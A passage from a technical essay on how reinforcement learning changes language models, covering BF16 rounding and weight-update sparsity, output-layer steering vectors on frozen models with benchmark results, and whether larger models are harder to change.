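Part of the effect comes from rounding. Models usually run in BF16, a number format that stores about two to three significant decimal digits. Rounding erases any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight, which is about 0.0002 for a weight of 0.05. A typical learning rate is 0.000003, and one step changes the weight by about that much, so a visible change would take about 65 steps in the same direction.

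In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same BF16 value. The pattern was similar in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training entirely in a more precise format eliminates the sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding makes the pattern more visible but does not fully explain it, because reinforcement learning updates also tend to fall outside the weights that contribute most to a matrix's main directions.

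Even without rounding, counting changed weights doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the new model matched or beat the first trained model on average. But they needed a full training run to identify those weights. A failed run can also leave most weights unchanged. If every story in every batch misses the wedding, plain REINFORCE with a group baseline has a gradient of zero and changes no weights, so by this count the model would look the easiest to control.

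It is also unclear how much of the solution carries over from one run to another. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in a second run with a different random seed, compared with 37% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different models trained with reinforcement learning do not converge on shared directions of change. Both findings can be true, because two runs can adjust many of the same weights in different ways.

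### Vectors added just before the output layer

Training can also leave every weight unchanged and still alter a model's output. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add vectors to a frozen model's final internal state, just before the output layer turns it into token scores. If h is the internal state at position t, and W and b are the output layer's fixed weights, the next-token probabilities become

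softmax( W(h + uₜ) + b )

where uₜ is the vector for that position. The vectors start at zero, and the program learns a new set for each prompt:

1. The model writes 16 or 32 responses using the current vectors.
2. A reward function scores each complete response.
3. A REINFORCE update adjusts the vectors instead of the model's weights.
4. A penalty pulls the vectors back toward zero according to how much they change the token probabilities.

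The program repeats these steps 16 or 32 times, then returns the best response found. The penalty approximates the KL divergence from the original model. Penalizing a vector's length instead would work poorly, because two vectors of the same length can have very different effects. For example, raising every token's score by the same amount changes no probabilities, so the penalty for it should be zero.

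Entesari and colleagues point out that their vectors generally can't produce the ideal distribution for training with a KL penalty. The vector at a given position doesn't depend on what the model has written so far, so it always multiplies the odds between two given tokens by the same factor.

The limitation appears in a text of two words, each "yes" or "no" with equal probability, where the reward is 1 if the words match. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy succeeds 88% of the time and writes "yes yes" and "no no" equally often. Steering can approach 100% by making "yes" almost certain at both positions, but then "no no" almost never appears. If the first word remains an even choice, no vector at the second position can raise the success rate above 50%, because the word it should favor depends on the first word.

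In a story, a vector can make the word "married" more likely at position 200, but it can't push harder in drafts where the couple are already engaged. The model's own probabilities still depend on the plot, which helps, but the added push is the same in every draft. It is therefore easier for the method to find one story that reaches the chosen ending than to produce the full variety of stories that do.

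### Results on four frozen models

Entesari and colleagues compared steering against best-of-N selection. Both methods used the same number of responses per prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. One task used a reward model trained on human preferences, and the other rewarded programs for passing tests. Each score is for the best response found.

| Frozen model | Preference reward, best-of-N → steering | Tests passed, best-of-N → steering |
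|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 → 9.29 | 70.3% → 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 → 9.56 | 73.9% → 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 → 10.80 | 73.3% → 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 → 10.25 | not tested |

They report that their method had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, though it tied with best-of-N in one of the six, Llama's programs. In the seventh, Llama's preference task, an earlier steering method scored higher, at 11.07. In tests on the two smaller models, their method took about twice as long per prompt as best-of-N and used about three times as much memory. With equal time, best-of-N could have drawn roughly twice as many responses, which would narrow the gap in reward.

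The preference gains don't rise or fall steadily with model size. The programming gains shrink as the models get larger, but the three models come from different families, and the largest had four times as many attempts. The scores also measure the best of hundreds of responses, so they don't show how often the steered model reaches the goal. The same reward model guided the search and judged the result, which is another limitation.

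The changes were also substantial. In a test on the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence from the original was 47.5, measured on texts the original model had written. The earlier steering method reached 304 and had a lower reward. Ideal training toward a single goal could, with a divergence of 47.5, guarantee an event that originally had a probability of about 2 in 10²¹. Much of the divergence must therefore have come from changes that were not strictly necessary for a higher reward.

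### Where the measurements of size conflict

The evidence on whether larger models are harder to change seems mixed. Larger Qwen models lost a trained style faster, while the larger Tulu model kept a greater share of its weights unchanged. These two results are compatible, because a model's behaviour can change a great deal when few of its weights do. In the travel-planning experiment, ease of learning was almost the same at all three model sizes. The larger gains with GPT-5.5 suggest that instruction following may even improve with capability.

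Ji and colleagues take larger models' faster return to their earlier behaviour as a sign that they resist alignment, but it could equally mean that they learn faster from whatever training comes next. Researchers could test this by taking several sizes of one model family with the same pretraining data, training each until it ends 90% of its stories with a wedding, and recording how many examples that took. They would then train these models on stories without weddings, and do the same with copies that had skipped the first round and were only prompted to write weddings 90% of the time. If larger models lost the behaviour faster than smaller ones when it had been trained, but not when it had been prompted, size would make trained control less durable. If they lost it faster in both cases, larger models would simply be quicker to change.
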